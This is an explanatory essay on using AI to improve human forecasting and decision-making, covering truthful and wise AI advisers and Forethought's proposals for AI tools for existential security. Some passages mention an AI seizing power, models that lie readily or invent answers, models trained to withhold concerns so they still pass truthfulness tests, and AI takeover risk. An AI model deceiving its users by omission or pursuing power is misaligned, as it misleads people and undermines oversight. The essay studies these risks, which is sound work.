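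Todd's plan works best if one business can produce both the profitable forecasts and the important ones. Shulman gave some reason to doubt this. He told 80,000 Hours that predictions of economic and political events would be very valuable to financial traders, but he didn't expect enormous funding for tools that tell politicians how their policies will affect the public, except perhaps from a government programme. A founder who needs revenue could easily keep postponing the free version for ministers.

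Shulman also thought that ordinary AI companies would develop much of the underlying ability anyway. An AI that writes software has to predict whether the software will crash, so getting better at programming involves getting better at some kinds of prediction. He made an exception for long-range forecasting, where developers run short of independent examples. They can train a model to predict what will happen to a million workers next year, because the workers' lives are largely separate. But the world has only one economy, and a model that has learned in training that there was a recession in 2008 has also learned something about unemployment and health in the years that followed, so questions about those outcomes no longer test it fairly.

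Small outside groups can't match the large companies' resources, but Shulman thought their independence was an enormous advantage. He encouraged them to act as watchdogs by testing the companies' models for dishonesty and bias.

He proposed that opponents check an AI's honesty separately, so that different parties could trust it. Computer scientists on the left and right would each train a model to predict events accurately, then examine its internal workings to find out what it believes, because its statements might be misleading. If both groups found the same belief about the effects of a tax, voters who couldn't follow the technical work would have a reason to accept it. Similarly, people can believe in plate tectonics because geologists of every religion do. Agreement is weaker evidence if both models learned from the same text, because they may have learned the same mistakes.

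The method also requires each side to be able to build a good model. Shulman thought the hardest case was a country that is behind in AI and must decide whether to accept a deal with the leader. That country might use its weaker models to cross-examine the leader's stronger ones, since checking an argument can be easier than finding it. This could reveal the truth about some critical questions even if the country never trusted the stronger models.

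### Capability and trust

In "What's Important in 'AI for Epistemics'?", which Forethought published in August, Finnveden divided the field into projects that improve AI's epistemic capabilities, such as forecasting, and projects that help the resulting information spread and help people trust it to the right degree. An accurate AI forecaster achieves little if ministers ignore it, and may do harm if they believe it on subjects where it does no better than guessing. Most of the article is about capabilities, but he explained that this was an accident of how he came to write it and that he didn't think trust was less important.

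To help people decide how far to trust a chatbot, evaluators could ask it pairs of questions that differ only in their political implications and see whether it answers one more evasively than the other. They could also test whether people know more or less about a subject after discussing it with the chatbot. Finnveden suggested a law against paying for favourable treatment by chatbots. Under such a law, Walmart could run its own chatbot to praise its shops, but it couldn't pay OpenAI to make ChatGPT more positive about them.

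On capabilities, Finnveden cared about how good AI is at helping people reach the truth compared with its other abilities. "Asymmetric persuasion" means that AI is better at persuading people of true things than of false ones. This gap matters because a general improvement in persuasiveness would help liars as much as honest people. Forethought's article cites an encouraging result from a test called "web of lies", in which the models of the time were significantly better at convincing people of truths than of falsehoods. Finnveden wondered whether this was only because developers had trained the models to be honest. Rohin Shah told him that, as far as Shah knew, the researchers had no trouble getting the model to lie.

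Finnveden also wanted AI to become more useful for understanding the world relative to building new technologies, because he feared that new technologies would cause accidents or fall into the wrong hands. He saw four typical differences, though all have exceptions:

| | Understanding | Building |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Forecasting, policy, geopolitical strategy, philosophy | Coding, AI research, biological research, robotics |
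| Feedback | Often slow or missing | Usually better |
| Precise mathematical models | Harder to make and less helpful | Easier to make and more helpful |
| Knowledge | Messy evidence from many disciplines | More specialised |
| Political bias | Often important to correct | Usually less of a problem |

He thought feedback and mathematics mattered most. Engineers can often rely on trial and error, but a government deciding whether to release a potentially catastrophic technology needs reasoning it can trust in advance. Research on how to check such reasoning should therefore help with understanding more than with building.

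Shulman's example of the programming AI counts against a sharp division, since building also requires prediction. But his exception for long-range forecasts fits Finnveden's distinction well. Both expected commercial work to leave a gap where feedback is scarce.

### Which projects would last?

Finnveden expected much of the work that improved AI forecasting in 2024 to be irrelevant within a couple of years. He proposed two tests for whether a project would stay useful: more computing power alone won't solve the problem, and the industry doesn't already have strong incentives to solve it.

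The first test comes from what AI researchers call the "bitter lesson", the idea that methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods that build in human knowledge. A program that forces a model to look up how often similar events have happened, then list arguments, then average several answers would probably fail this test. Finnveden expected later models to use each step when it was useful, without such a program. Teaching AI to carry out longer tasks fails the second test, because companies will put huge effort into that anyway.

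He thought that generating forecasting questions automatically would pass both. One AI system writes questions about tomorrow's newspaper, another answers them, and a third reads the paper the next day and marks the answers. Extra computing power produces more questions to train on, so the method gains from progress and does well on the first test. But he feared that existing models weren't quite good enough and that the next generation might make the project much easier, which is partly a reason to wait. The second test is harder to pass because investors will pay for good forecasts and AI companies are always looking for training data, so someone may well build such a system for profit.

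The case for starting now is stronger for Finnveden's experiments on which arguments lead people towards the truth. For example, researchers could give volunteers AI advice about events in the coming year, make some of it deliberately misleading, and see which kinds of argument help the volunteers tell the difference. More computing power can't replace the volunteers or shorten the wait for the events. Researchers also can't make up for a late start by using past events, as they could with a model, because the volunteers already know what happened. Companies have a reason to study how people can check AI on technical tasks, and Finnveden mentioned teams at Anthropic and DeepMind working on this. They have less reason to study politically charged questions, where he expected the results to differ. The main doubt is whether lessons from today's AI would protect people against a far more persuasive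 system.

A project could also be useful even if its method soon became obsolete, because an impressive demonstration might persuade governments and AI companies to prepare for better tools. Finnveden was only "somewhat" enthusiastic about this approach, because he didn't know whether a forecasting demonstration would impress people more than their general sense of how clever AI had become. Still, the possibility means that failing his tests shouldn't be enough to rule a project out.

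At least one of his suggestions seems to have stayed neglected. He wanted researchers to study whether developers could train a model on text in date order, so that they could stop at any year and ask the model about the next. The researchers would need to start early, because a company has to commit to the order before an expensive training run. When a reader asked almost a year later whether anyone had worked on his questions about this, he knew of no one who had.

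### What would accurate beliefs prevent?

In the August article, Finnveden also estimated that well-calibrated beliefs about the risk would more than halve his probability of an AI takeover. This requires that accurate beliefs would prevent more than half of the takeovers he feared. For example, if people underestimate the risk in 80 per cent of the futures that end in takeover, and accurate beliefs would prevent takeover in 70 per cent of those, the probability falls by 56 per cent (0.8 × 0.7). If accurate beliefs would prevent it in only 60 per cent, the probability falls by 48 per cent, which is less than he estimated. He gave no figures for either proportion.

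"Well-calibrated" also has to be read more broadly than its strict definition. If 15 per cent of advanced AI systems would try to take over, someone who gives every system a 15 per cent chance of doing so is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which ones to stop. Finnveden also wrote of "reasonable" beliefs, so he presumably had better-informed people in mind.

The larger assumption is that people who see the danger will act on it. He expected a government that believed the risk was significant to stop companies from racing within its borders. He was less sure about races between countries, but "decently optimistic" that they would find a way to stop if everyone involved put the risk at 20 per cent or more. The main exception he named is a race in which countries fear losing to a rival almost as much as they fear a takeover.

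A country that correctly judges the risk of an AI takeover may still keep racing, depending on how bad it thinks losing would be. Suppose the leading country values winning the race at 100 and a takeover at 0. It correctly believes that racing has a 20 per cent chance of causing a takeover and that it will otherwise win, so racing is worth 80 (0.8 × 100). A joint pause would remove the danger but let the rival catch up, giving each an even chance of winning later. If the country values losing at 90, the pause is worth 95 (the average of 100 and 90), and the country should want it. If it values losing at 50, the pause is worth only 75, and it will keep racing.

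Better forecasts could still help in the second case if the country had exaggerated how bad losing would be. Otherwise it needs a deal that makes losing less terrible, such as a promise to share the benefits, and a way to check that the rival keeps it. The estimate is also for a world where people already hold accurate beliefs. A tool that convinces only some of them would achieve less, perhaps much less if the people it fails to convince run the leading AI project.

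### Ozzie Gooen's earlier version

Ozzie Gooen, who runs the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, arguably proposed the field first. In 2021 he urged effective altruists to study how best to improve humanity's "wisdom and intelligence". He wanted them to compare very different options, including rationality teaching, online education, forecasting systems, brain-computer interfaces and advanced AI short of general intelligence. One reader objected that wisdom and intelligence sounded like qualities of individuals, not groups. The word "epistemics" avoids that problem but is less familiar.

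In a companion post, Gooen argued that software might be able to automate most of today's common decisions within about 30 years. He guessed, very roughly, that $100 billion of work over 20 years could produce systems that outperformed most people on their 10,000 most important decisions each year. His examples included which job to take and whether to accept a salesperson's offer of a home loan. The software wouldn't have to be especially accurate, because people often make such decisions badly. It could start by offering suggestions and gradually take over, as cars have begun to do with parts of driving.

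A commenter feared that people used to trusting AI would be in more danger when general AI arrived. The reply was that people might use early AI to become wiser and then make a safe plan for general AI, perhaps to build it very slowly or delay it indefinitely. This is nearly the whole argument for AI for epistemics. However, Gooen's post has little of the urgency that Todd and Finnveden felt in 2024, and it treats better everyday decisions as a large benefit in themselves.

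Gooen published first, but he wasn't necessarily the main source of the later articles. Finnveden listed Gooen's newer writing on forecasting with language models among previous work on the subject, though he credited many of his own ideas to Shulman. He and Gooen also pictured the technology somewhat differently. Gooen thought good AI forecasters would probably need a lot of software around the language model to gather data, question people and present the results, while Finnveden expected the fixed steps in such software to disappear as models improved.

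## From truthful AI to wise AI

An AI adviser can make only true statements and still help someone make a bad decision. Suppose a health minister asks an AI adviser which of two diagnostic systems to buy for every hospital in the country. The adviser replies that system A diagnosed 94 per cent of test cases correctly, that system B diagnosed 91 per cent correctly, and that A is cheaper. All of this is true, and the minister signs a ten-year contract for A.

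The minister may have made a serious mistake. The developers tested both systems mostly on patients under 60, so nobody knows how well either works on older people. Accuracy and price may also matter less than whether doctors will still be able to diagnose patients when the system fails. The ministry could have tried both systems in a few hospitals first, but the minister asked only which one to buy. The adviser did nothing wrong by the standard in *Truthful AI*, which applies to statements, because all of the adviser's statements were true.

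Owen Cotton-Barratt, a co-author of that paper, turned to failures of this kind in April 2024. His *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* (2024) offered $25,000 in prizes for writing on how AI might come to think wisely. He ran the competition with AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely effects of advanced AI.

### The 2024 essay competition

Cotton-Barratt used "wisdom" to mean roughly "thinking/planning which is good at avoiding large-scale errors". A plan is smart but not wise if each clever step follows from the last, yet the plan as a whole defeats its original purpose. He used "philosophy" to mean looking for answers by thinking when the answers can't be observed. He worried that AI might get better at clever action faster than at wise action, and thought this might be a problem of differential technological development. He didn't argue against truthfulness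 standards.

He had AI's mistakes in mind as well as people's. For example, an AI system might wipe out humanity to secure its power and later, on reflection, wish it hadn't. A wiser system might have foreseen that regret. But wisdom in this sense protects people only from an AI that would regret killing them, because a system that would be content with the result hasn't made an error by its own standards.

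The suggested questions fell into four groups. The first was about what makes thinking wise and how to measure it. The second was about which kinds of philosophy language models do well, and whether researchers could test the models on new questions while withholding the answers. The third was about planning, such as which parts of the research people would have to do themselves. The fourth was about institutions, including what would let voters and officials trust wise advice from AI when it deserved trust.

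According to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, the competition received 90 entries. Wei Dai was due to help judge but withdrew because of timing. The judges had planned a first prize of $10,000, but they agreed more about which four entries were best than about their order, so they divided the money more evenly. Ten runners-up received $500 each.

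| Prize | Winner | Main idea | A judge's reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7,000 | Rudolf Laine | Much of wisdom is past experience stored in habits, customs and instincts | Following inherited habits is only sometimes wise |
| $6,000 | Thane Ruthenis | Wisdom consists of rules of thumb for predicting what will happen if people follow their other rules of thumb | Many claims lack supporting arguments |
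| $4,000 | Chris Leong | Developers could train wise AI in several ways, such as having it imitate people they consider wise | The case for imitation wasn't convincing |
| $3,000 | Gabriel Recchia | Researchers should build datasets for skills such as spotting errors and misleading statements | Too little detail to guide a project |

Laine distinguished two ways of solving a problem. A doctor who works through a list of possible illnesses is finding the answer on the spot, while one who recognises the illness at a glance is using experience from thousands of earlier patients. Laine called the second "amortised optimisation" and thought much of wisdom depends on it. Past experience is less useful when the world changes quickly, so he expected amortised optimisation to matter somewhat less as AI speeds up change. He suggested that people could use AI simulations to prepare for new situations,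 but doubted this would help if their whole way of thinking about the problem was wrong.

One of the judges, the philosopher David Manley, objected that stored experience isn't wise in itself. Some customs survive because they spread easily, not because they help anyone. Someone who follows a custom wisely has a reason to think it still works. Manley advised Laine's readers to also read a runner-up entry by Oscar Delaney, who argued against making AI wise. Delaney thinks of wisdom as intuition that is hard to justify, so others have to take it on faith. An adviser that told the minister only that the contract felt wrong might be right, but the minister would have no way to check. Delaney would prefer early advanced AI to reason carefully, in steps that people can follow.

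Delaney's objection holds against mysterious advice, but not against everything the organisers meant by wisdom. Two other runners-up, Ashwin Acharya and Michaelah Gertz-Billingsley, proposed government advisers that answer the questions officials should have asked as well as the ones they did. If such an adviser reminded the minister that a trial was possible, the minister could easily check.

After reading the entries, Manley was more optimistic that people could make AI wise, but hesitant about whether they should. He thought AI that supports human reasoning was more promising, partly because it doesn't need to be wise itself. For example, a map of the arguments in a debate can help philosophers even if it doesn't include a verdict on them. Another judge, Bradford Saad, became more convinced that a grand theory of how to automate philosophy would be extremely hard to find. He wanted more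 practical work, such as datasets and tests of models' philosophical reasoning.

The third, Andreas Stuhlmüller of Elicit, thought the area "really needs a lot of work". He wanted research with clear concepts, sound reasoning and a connection to experiments or working tools, and estimated that the essays met one or one and a half of these three criteria on average. He thought none of them directly addressed the questions about planning and institutions.

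### "Imagining and building wise machines"

AI Impacts (2024) published prize-winning essays in October. A month later, psychologists and computer scientists, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, gave a more detailed account of wisdom in *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines wisdom as a set of strategies for handling intractable problems, those that analysis alone can't solve.

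A problem can be intractable for several reasons. It may involve values that share no common scale, or a choice that will change what the person making it wants. People may be unable to list the possible outcomes or give them sensible probabilities. Events may be chaotic, follow rules that keep changing, or be unlike anything people have experienced. Finding the best answer may also take far too much computing power.

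Johnson and colleagues divide the strategies into two levels. Object-level strategies deal with the problem itself, and include rules of thumb, such as "avoid the worst case", and stories about how one event might lead to another. Metacognitive strategies are ways of managing the object-level ones by thinking about one's own thinking. They include checking whether there is enough information to use a strategy, choosing between strategies that conflict, and rejecting a result that makes no sense. The minister's adviser, for instance, might have to choose between "buy the most accurate system" and "try before committing".

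They give six examples of metacognitive processes, which the table applies to the hospital decision:

| Process | What it involves | What the adviser might say |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | Knowing the limits of one's knowledge | "I have no reliable figures for patients over 60." |
| Epistemic deference | Accepting others' expertise where appropriate | "On older patients, trust your geriatricians over me." |
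| Scenario flexibility | Considering different ways events could unfold | "What will hospitals do if the system fails for a week?" |
| Context adaptability | Noticing how a case resembles or differs from others | "The tests were in city hospitals, and half of yours are rural." |
| Perspective seeking | Gathering views that add information | "Nurses who have used system A may know about other problems." |
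| Viewpoint balancing | Recognising and reconciling conflicting interests | "Taxpayers would save money, but rural patients would bear most of the risk." |

Johnson and colleagues argue that better metacognition would make AI more reliable in new situations, easier to understand, better at cooperating and safer. They also suggest that developers might do better to align AI with good strategies than with the "right" values, because people disagree about values and today's may be mistaken. One such strategy is to avoid actions that are harmful by any of several conflicting standards. That would prevent some disasters, but delay can also be harmful. For example, patients may die while a ministry waits to adopt a diagnostic system that works.

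Johnson and colleagues expect wiser machines to pose fewer dangers than merely smarter ones, because studies find that people with wise metacognition tend to care more about the common good. This is weak evidence about AI, since the people studied had human emotions and upbringings, and a machine could learn to consider other people's perspectives in order to exploit them. Johnson and colleagues list malicious use of wise AI among their open questions. Their stronger argument is that companies are already rapidly making AI more capable, and doing so without also making it wiser seems worse than doing both.

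To test AI for wisdom, Johnson and colleagues would start with tasks psychologists use on people. Participants read about a social dilemma, or a choice between options that are hard to compare, and reflect on what to do. Raters then score the reflections against fixed criteria. For AI, the researchers would write new, detailed versions, so that a model couldn't rely on examples from its training. Some would be about decisions an AI agent might itself face, such as whether to carry out an ethically doubtful request. Other models could do the scoring if their scores matched those of human raters.

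One weakness is that a model can learn to sound wise without being wise. Language models are trained on plenty of humble, balanced prose, and a rater may not be able to tell whether the humility in an answer affected the decision. Johnson and colleagues want to assess the reasoning as well as the result, because an answer may please a judge for the wrong reasons. But they note that AI systems can give false explanations of how they reached an answer. They conclude that no test can replace real-world experience, and that society should therefore adopt such systems slowly.

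### What researchers have measured

Intellectual humility is easier to test than the rest because researchers can compare a model's stated confidence with its accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It reports 95 per cent confidence in half of its answers, and 80 per cent of those are correct. It reports 75 per cent confidence in the other half, and 50 per cent of those are correct. The model has some metacognitive sensitivity, since it is more confident in the group of answers that is more often correct. But it is poorly calibrated, because its average confidence is 85 per cent and its accuracy is only 65 per cent.

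The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* reports that people and language models are both overconfident and only modestly able to tell their correct answers from their incorrect ones, and that models may also fail to communicate uncertainty they represent internally. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025), a review of this research, stresses that users need to know when they can rely on a model's advice. If models already represent their uncertainty, developers may be able to get them to express it without making them more capable, which Finnveden would prefer.

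This research measures only a small part of what Johnson and colleagues mean by wisdom. For example, a model could give perfectly calibrated estimates of the diagnostic systems' accuracy and still never suggest a trial.

*The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint*, an essay on the blog Inspecting Intelligence, suggests testing whether models will challenge questions that rest on false assumptions. A researcher could ask why the logician Kurt Gödel proved that arithmetic is inconsistent, which he did not do, or which moral theory is correct, as though philosophers had settled it. The writer knew of nobody who had measured this. The essay also proposes having trained philosophers grade a model's reasoning, including whether it noticed the false assumption and kept track of its uncertainty. AI companies may need to find these graders outside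 their own staff. Dai has complained that their alignment teams have almost no oversight from professional philosophers, and could name only one philosopher, Amanda Askell, who worked in alignment or closely with its researchers.

### The feedback problem

Dai also raised the main objection to expecting wise AI soon. As the Inspecting Intelligence essay summarises it, AI is skewed even more than people are towards being good at short tasks with easily checked answers. Developers have recently made large gains in mathematics and programming with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a model tries many problems and a program rewards it for correct answers. But no program can mark answers in philosophy or long-range strategy this way.

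Such training may even make models less wise. If a model gets one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", it should always guess, because even a guess with a 20 per cent chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average. The essay cites OpenAI's o3, which made up answers to 33 per cent of factual questions about people, compared with 16 per cent for its predecessor, o1. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current models, but they show that a newer reasoning model can be worse at admitting ignorance.

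Where answers are known, developers can correct this by subtracting a point for each wrong answer. The same guess would then be worth −0.6 points (0.2 − 0.8), and the model would do better to admit ignorance. Philosophy has no answer key, so developers can't score answers this way. They could train a model on an AI judge's ratings of philosophical quality, but the model's answers would probably drift towards the views already built into the judge.

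Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, makes a broader version of the argument. He thinks AI gets good at what it can practise, and that for most tasks the available text only describes the work. Code is an exception because the text is the work itself, but there is no comparable record of people negotiating with the Houthis. Automatic checks can mislead even for code. Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that passed a well-known programming test's automatic grading.

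Reed's point about missing records applies better to strategy than to philosophy. Philosophers do much of their work in writing, and models have been trained on a great deal of it, but these texts lack an agreed verdict on who was right. AI could add many more arguments, but Dai warns that it might pursue unpromising ones or write more than anyone could read. He fears that people would then be tempted to let AI draw the conclusions.

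Optimists reply that models are behind on metacognition but improving, and that developers have several ways to help them catch up. There is some evidence for this. Johnson and colleagues wrote that the best models have rudimentary metacognition, such as deciding when to stop searching for an answer. The training that Dai worries about also teaches models to check their steps, keep a long argument coherent and sometimes correct a mistake. The Inspecting Intelligence essay describes forecasting as the easiest of the lagging fields to improve, because developers can correct a model's overconfidence afterwards by comparing its forecasts with events.

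However, all of these gains are easiest to confirm where someone can check the result. They address the objection fairly well for short-range forecasting but not for philosophy, where a model that reconsiders its argument may replace one persuasive mistake with another. The possible harm from current training is also uncertain. The essay reports no known comparison of the same model's philosophical ability at different stages of training, and proposes that companies save copies from each stage so that researchers could make one.

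Reed finds the lag reassuring. If AI needs long practice in the real world to become good at most things, superintelligence will arrive more slowly. Dai has less reason to be reassured, since AI could still speed up dangerous technology and persuasion while philosophy made no progress. He also sees a danger in solving the problem. People learn from far fewer examples than AI does, and an AI that could learn as efficiently could improve at philosophy, but probably at everything else too. Dai has asked whether anyone can improve AI's judgement in fields with little data without greatly increasing its general capabilities. Linh Chi Nguyen, one of the competition's judges, had a similar worry about a runner-up's proposal to improve a kind of deduction. She guessed that the harm from advancing dangerous capabilities would outweigh the benefit to philosophy.

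### Wisdom joined truthfulness

Interest in truthfulness has continued alongside the newer interest in wisdom. Forethought's 2024 article listed tests of popular chatbots' truthfulness as well as work on their reasoning, and 80,000 Hours included fact-checking among its recommended projects in 2025. The two aims are also compatible. Everything the adviser says in the hospital table could be true, and a truthful adviser becomes wiser largely by learning which truths the minister needs to hear.

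A more recent proposal, *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, explicitly calls for AI that is both honest and wise. It describes AI advisers that would warn governments and companies against an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, and suggests "Epistemic Virtue Evals" to test whether models have the reasoning habits of a trustworthy adviser. Such advisers would need both qualities because an honest one without much wisdom might answer every question about chips and budgets but never mention the larger danger, and a wise but dishonest one might see the danger and hide it.

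The proposal compares a good adviser to a doctor, who serves the patient's health even when the patient wants to hear something else. AI companies have a reason to want a different kind of adviser, and could train their models not to express concerns about AI development. A model trained this way might pass a test of truthfulness because it had said nothing false. To catch the omission, a tester would have to know what a wise adviser would have said.

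## AI tools for existential security, 2025 to 2026

In March 2025, Forethought published two papers, three days apart, that made good advice from AI part of a larger plan. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse explained why they expected governments and companies to need a lot of help. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt listed tools that might provide that help and ways to get them built sooner.

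Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the number of AI "researchers" could grow 25-fold a year, because the cost of running an AI model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year and the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5 times. They think that if these trends last until AI does as much research as people do, a century of technological progress will probably follow in less than ten years. They expect this progress to be uneven, with mathematics and software moving faster than drug development, which has to wait for experiments.

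To show how this would affect decisions, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into a single decade. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. People would still think at their normal speed, so it would be as if the century had taken its usual time but everyone had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers could make up some of the lost time, but someone would still have to read the advice and get a parliament or a board to approve it.

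Rohin Shah had suggested leaving philosophical problems to superintelligence, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this approach for problems that will probably come late, such as nanotechnology. But, like Finnveden, they worry that AI may cause problems before it can help solve them, and that officials may not trust or know how to use an AI adviser that first becomes available in the middle of a crisis.

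MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want people to start building AI forecasters, policy advisers, tutors for politicians and assistants that check arguments in real time. They also ask governments to change their security rules, sign confidentiality agreements with AI companies and train staff, because British and American civil servants working on sensitive subjects couldn't easily use the best publicly available models. Finally, they suggest agreeing in advance on what would count as the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Otherwise each advance might seem too small to act on.

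None of this ensures that people will follow good advice. Officials can already consult impartial experts, but often choose advisers for loyalty or familiarity. People who learn that AI can produce persuasive arguments for anything may also become more stubborn, and ignore its good arguments along with its bad ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse still expect AI to improve reasoning overall. They cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, an effect that lasted a couple of months.

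### Three kinds of tools

In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, published by Forethought on 14 March, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt sort the most promising tools by which step in handling a danger they support: seeing it, agreeing on what to do, or doing it.

| Kind of tool | Role | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Seeing the danger and the options | Forecasting, fact-checking, help with philosophy |
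| Coordination | Agreeing on a plan | Negotiation, treaty verification, monitoring that protects privacy |
| Risk-targeted | Carrying it out | Automated safety research, stronger information security, screening for dangerous viruses |

Suppose two countries are considering a treaty to pause training more powerful AI. An AI forecaster could tell both how dangerous continuing would be. Each might still refuse to sign because it didn't trust the other to stop, and neither would want foreign inspectors in its data centres. An AI inspector could examine each country's secret information, report only whether that country was complying, and forget the rest. Automated safety research could then help both countries use the pause well.

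The combination improves on purely epistemic proposals, which do little about distrust. But it is harder to carry out, because all three kinds of tools have to work and both countries have to trust the inspector. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt don't claim that their categories are definitive. A tool that increased crop yields might also reduce existential risk, if hunger makes war more likely.

### Four levers

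The paper describes four ways to bring a tool forward. Take a tool that looks for serious mistakes in government plans.

Developers could train a model to find mistakes in plans, using a collection of failed plans with notes on what went wrong. They could also write a test that measures how many of the mistakes a model finds. If the scoring is reliable, a model can practise without a person marking every attempt, much as DeepMind's AlphaGo improved at Go by playing against itself. But training a model to do well on a test may also improve its other abilities, including dangerous ones, so Forethought prefers tests that have little of this effect.

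**Scaffolding** is the software around a model that makes it, for example, look up similar plans and check its first answer. The next model may not need the scaffolding. Finnveden counted that against projects that build it, while Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think the work can still be worthwhile if the tool is useful during a critical few months or produces data for its successor.

As AI does more of the research, choosing what to study largely becomes choosing how to use computing power. If its leaders wanted to, a company could move thousands of automated researchers almost overnight from making models more capable to improving a tool that finds mistakes. Supporters of such tools would need to persuade those leaders beforehand.

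**Non-AI barriers.** Ministries may have no secure way to share their plans with the tool, or may never have heard of it. A better interface, a trusted brand or stronger privacy protection could then help more than a better model.

The first two levers suit small teams. Compute allocation depends on a few company leaders and officials, and it becomes more important as AI takes over research. The plan therefore relies more on persuading powerful people than its list of tools suggests.

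### When three months matter

An invented example helps test the hope that gaining a few months could put protection ahead of the danger. In September, an AI system becomes available that lets a small group cheaply run a convincing, personalised disinformation campaign. A tool that traces false claims to their source would normally be ready in November, but a charity pays for extra engineers, which brings it forward three months to August, before the AI system is available. If the tool would normally have been ready the following March, the same gain would bring it forward only to December, three months after the AI system became available.

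| | Disinformation system | Tracing tool without extra money | Tracing tool with extra money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | September | November | August | Tool arrives a month early |
| Second version | September | March | December | Tool arrives three months late |

The charity achieves the same speed-up in both cases, but changes the order only in the first. In general, a speed-up changes the order only when the tool would otherwise have been late by less than the time gained. If a tool is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 24 months late, a three-month gain will put it first one time in eight. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt don't estimate how close such races usually are, so it is hard to say how much a typical project would achieve.

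The second version may still be useful. Disinformation does damage month after month, so cutting the unprotected period from six months to three might prevent much of it. The same cut would help little against a danger that did all its harm on the first day.

Even in the first version, protection could still come too late. According to a footnote in the paper, people need time to build other systems on top of a protective capability. If newspapers take two months to install the tracing tool, they will still be unprotected in September. The extra engineers might also discover something that helps the makers of the disinformation system. If that brings the system forward by six weeks, to mid-July, the tool will be late again.

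### Relation to def/acc

The name def/acc is a variant of d/acc, Buterin's defensive accelerationism. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, write that their proposal could be seen as def/acc applied to AI, with more emphasis on existential security and less on defending society in general. It could also be seen as the accelerating half of differential technological development. The comparison with def/acc shows that they knew of it and saw the overlap, but not that they got their idea from it.

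Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt call their approach "differential application development" because it tries to speed up particular uses of AI without changing the underlying technology. The alternative is to promote safer ways of building AI, which they think could have longer-lasting effects because later developers build on what already exists. For example, developers could build agents from a language model and ordinary software, with intermediate steps that people can read, instead of training the whole agent as a single opaque system. But promoting such designs might mean competing with very rich companies, and it could speed up AI as a whole.

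Proponents of AI tools for existential security favour speeding up good uses of AI over slowing down bad ones, partly because this provokes less opposition. People who want to delay a technology have to oppose those earnestly trying to build it, whereas almost everyone can support a useful tool. But fact-checkers in general have broader support than any particular fact-checker. A politician who lies a lot won't welcome one, and a country that plans to cheat on a treaty has good reason to obstruct verification.

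### Thirty per cent of the field

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think perhaps 30 per cent of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on AI tools for existential security, and that more than half might eventually do so. 80,000 Hours asks for a few hundred more people. The two recommendations could be closer than they sound, depending on the size of the field. The 30 per cent covers all three kinds of tools, so it would include someone who automates safety research but never works on epistemic tools.

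They argue that AI will do a growing share of the world's important work, so directing that work could achieve more than doing some of it by hand. They also think many people can build tools in parallel, while people in politics have to compete for access to a few important decisions. These are good reasons to expand the area, but they don't justify a particular percentage, and the paper doesn't show how 30 per cent would compare with 10 or 50. The methods it proposes also include winning over the same company leaders and governments that political work tries to influence.

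Some current work may also become unnecessary. If AI will soon be able to do a task cheaply, people can leave it until then and work on something else. The paper advises people to look for plans that only make sense with an enormous amount of cheap labour. For example, a contact-tracing app could give each user detailed advice about their exposure to a disease, or a research group could have AI check every new finding against all the group's existing beliefs and point out where its strategy needs rethinking.

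### Will the market build them anyway?

The appendices list several ways a project could be futile. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities. If a charity pays for a tool, investors may put their money elsewhere, leaving total funding unchanged. AI may later be able to reproduce the whole project for almost nothing. A new generation of models may make the work irrelevant, as deep learning did with earlier translation software.

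Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt reply that the market can take a year or two to adjust, which might be long enough. They advise choosing tools that companies have little reason to build, or work that AI can't easily speed up, such as experiments with human volunteers. They also suggest demonstrating a tool's value so that companies copy it.

This is persuasive for work with volunteers, as in Finnveden's proposed experiments, but less so for neglected tools in general. Companies often neglect a product because few people want it, and an unused tool can't protect anyone, however early it arrives. An AI treaty inspector may be an exception, since it has few possible customers but could be extremely valuable to them.

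### Could they speed up dangerous AI?

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt answer this in the appendices by separating tools by how close they are to AI research. An automated negotiator, which is far from AI research, might attract investment to AI in general, but it would also take talented people away from more central work, so they expect its net effect on the arrival of transformative AI to be very small.

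For tools closer to AI research, "AI Tools for Existential Security" recommends weighing the benefit of having the tool earlier against how much better prepared the world would be if AI arrived later. It counts faster AI progress as a drawback where it leaves the world worse off. It also predicts that doing without good tools will become more harmful as AI becomes more important.

This is a sensible way to frame the choice, but it doesn't resolve the hardest case, automated safety research. Such research is among the most valuable tools on the paper's list, but also one of the most likely to help with ordinary AI research, because both involve running experiments on models. The answer depends on how valuable one thinks an extra month of preparation is, and the appendices don't settle this.

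People also disagree about whether earlier AI progress is bad. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that starting an intelligence explosion sooner might spread it over a longer period. If researchers find some of the easy improvements now, fewer will be left for AI to find all at once, and people will have longer to use good AI advice before the worst dangers arrive. Anyone who accepts this will worry less about speeding up AI, but a mistake would be serious because the lost time could not be recovered.

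### Could they help the wrong people?

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that the coordination tools they propose could also help a small group seize power over everyone else and keep it. They are particularly worried about tools for making binding commitments. A country could use one to make a threat it couldn't withdraw, and others might race to do the same. Humanity could also bind itself to a choice before it was wise enough to choose well.

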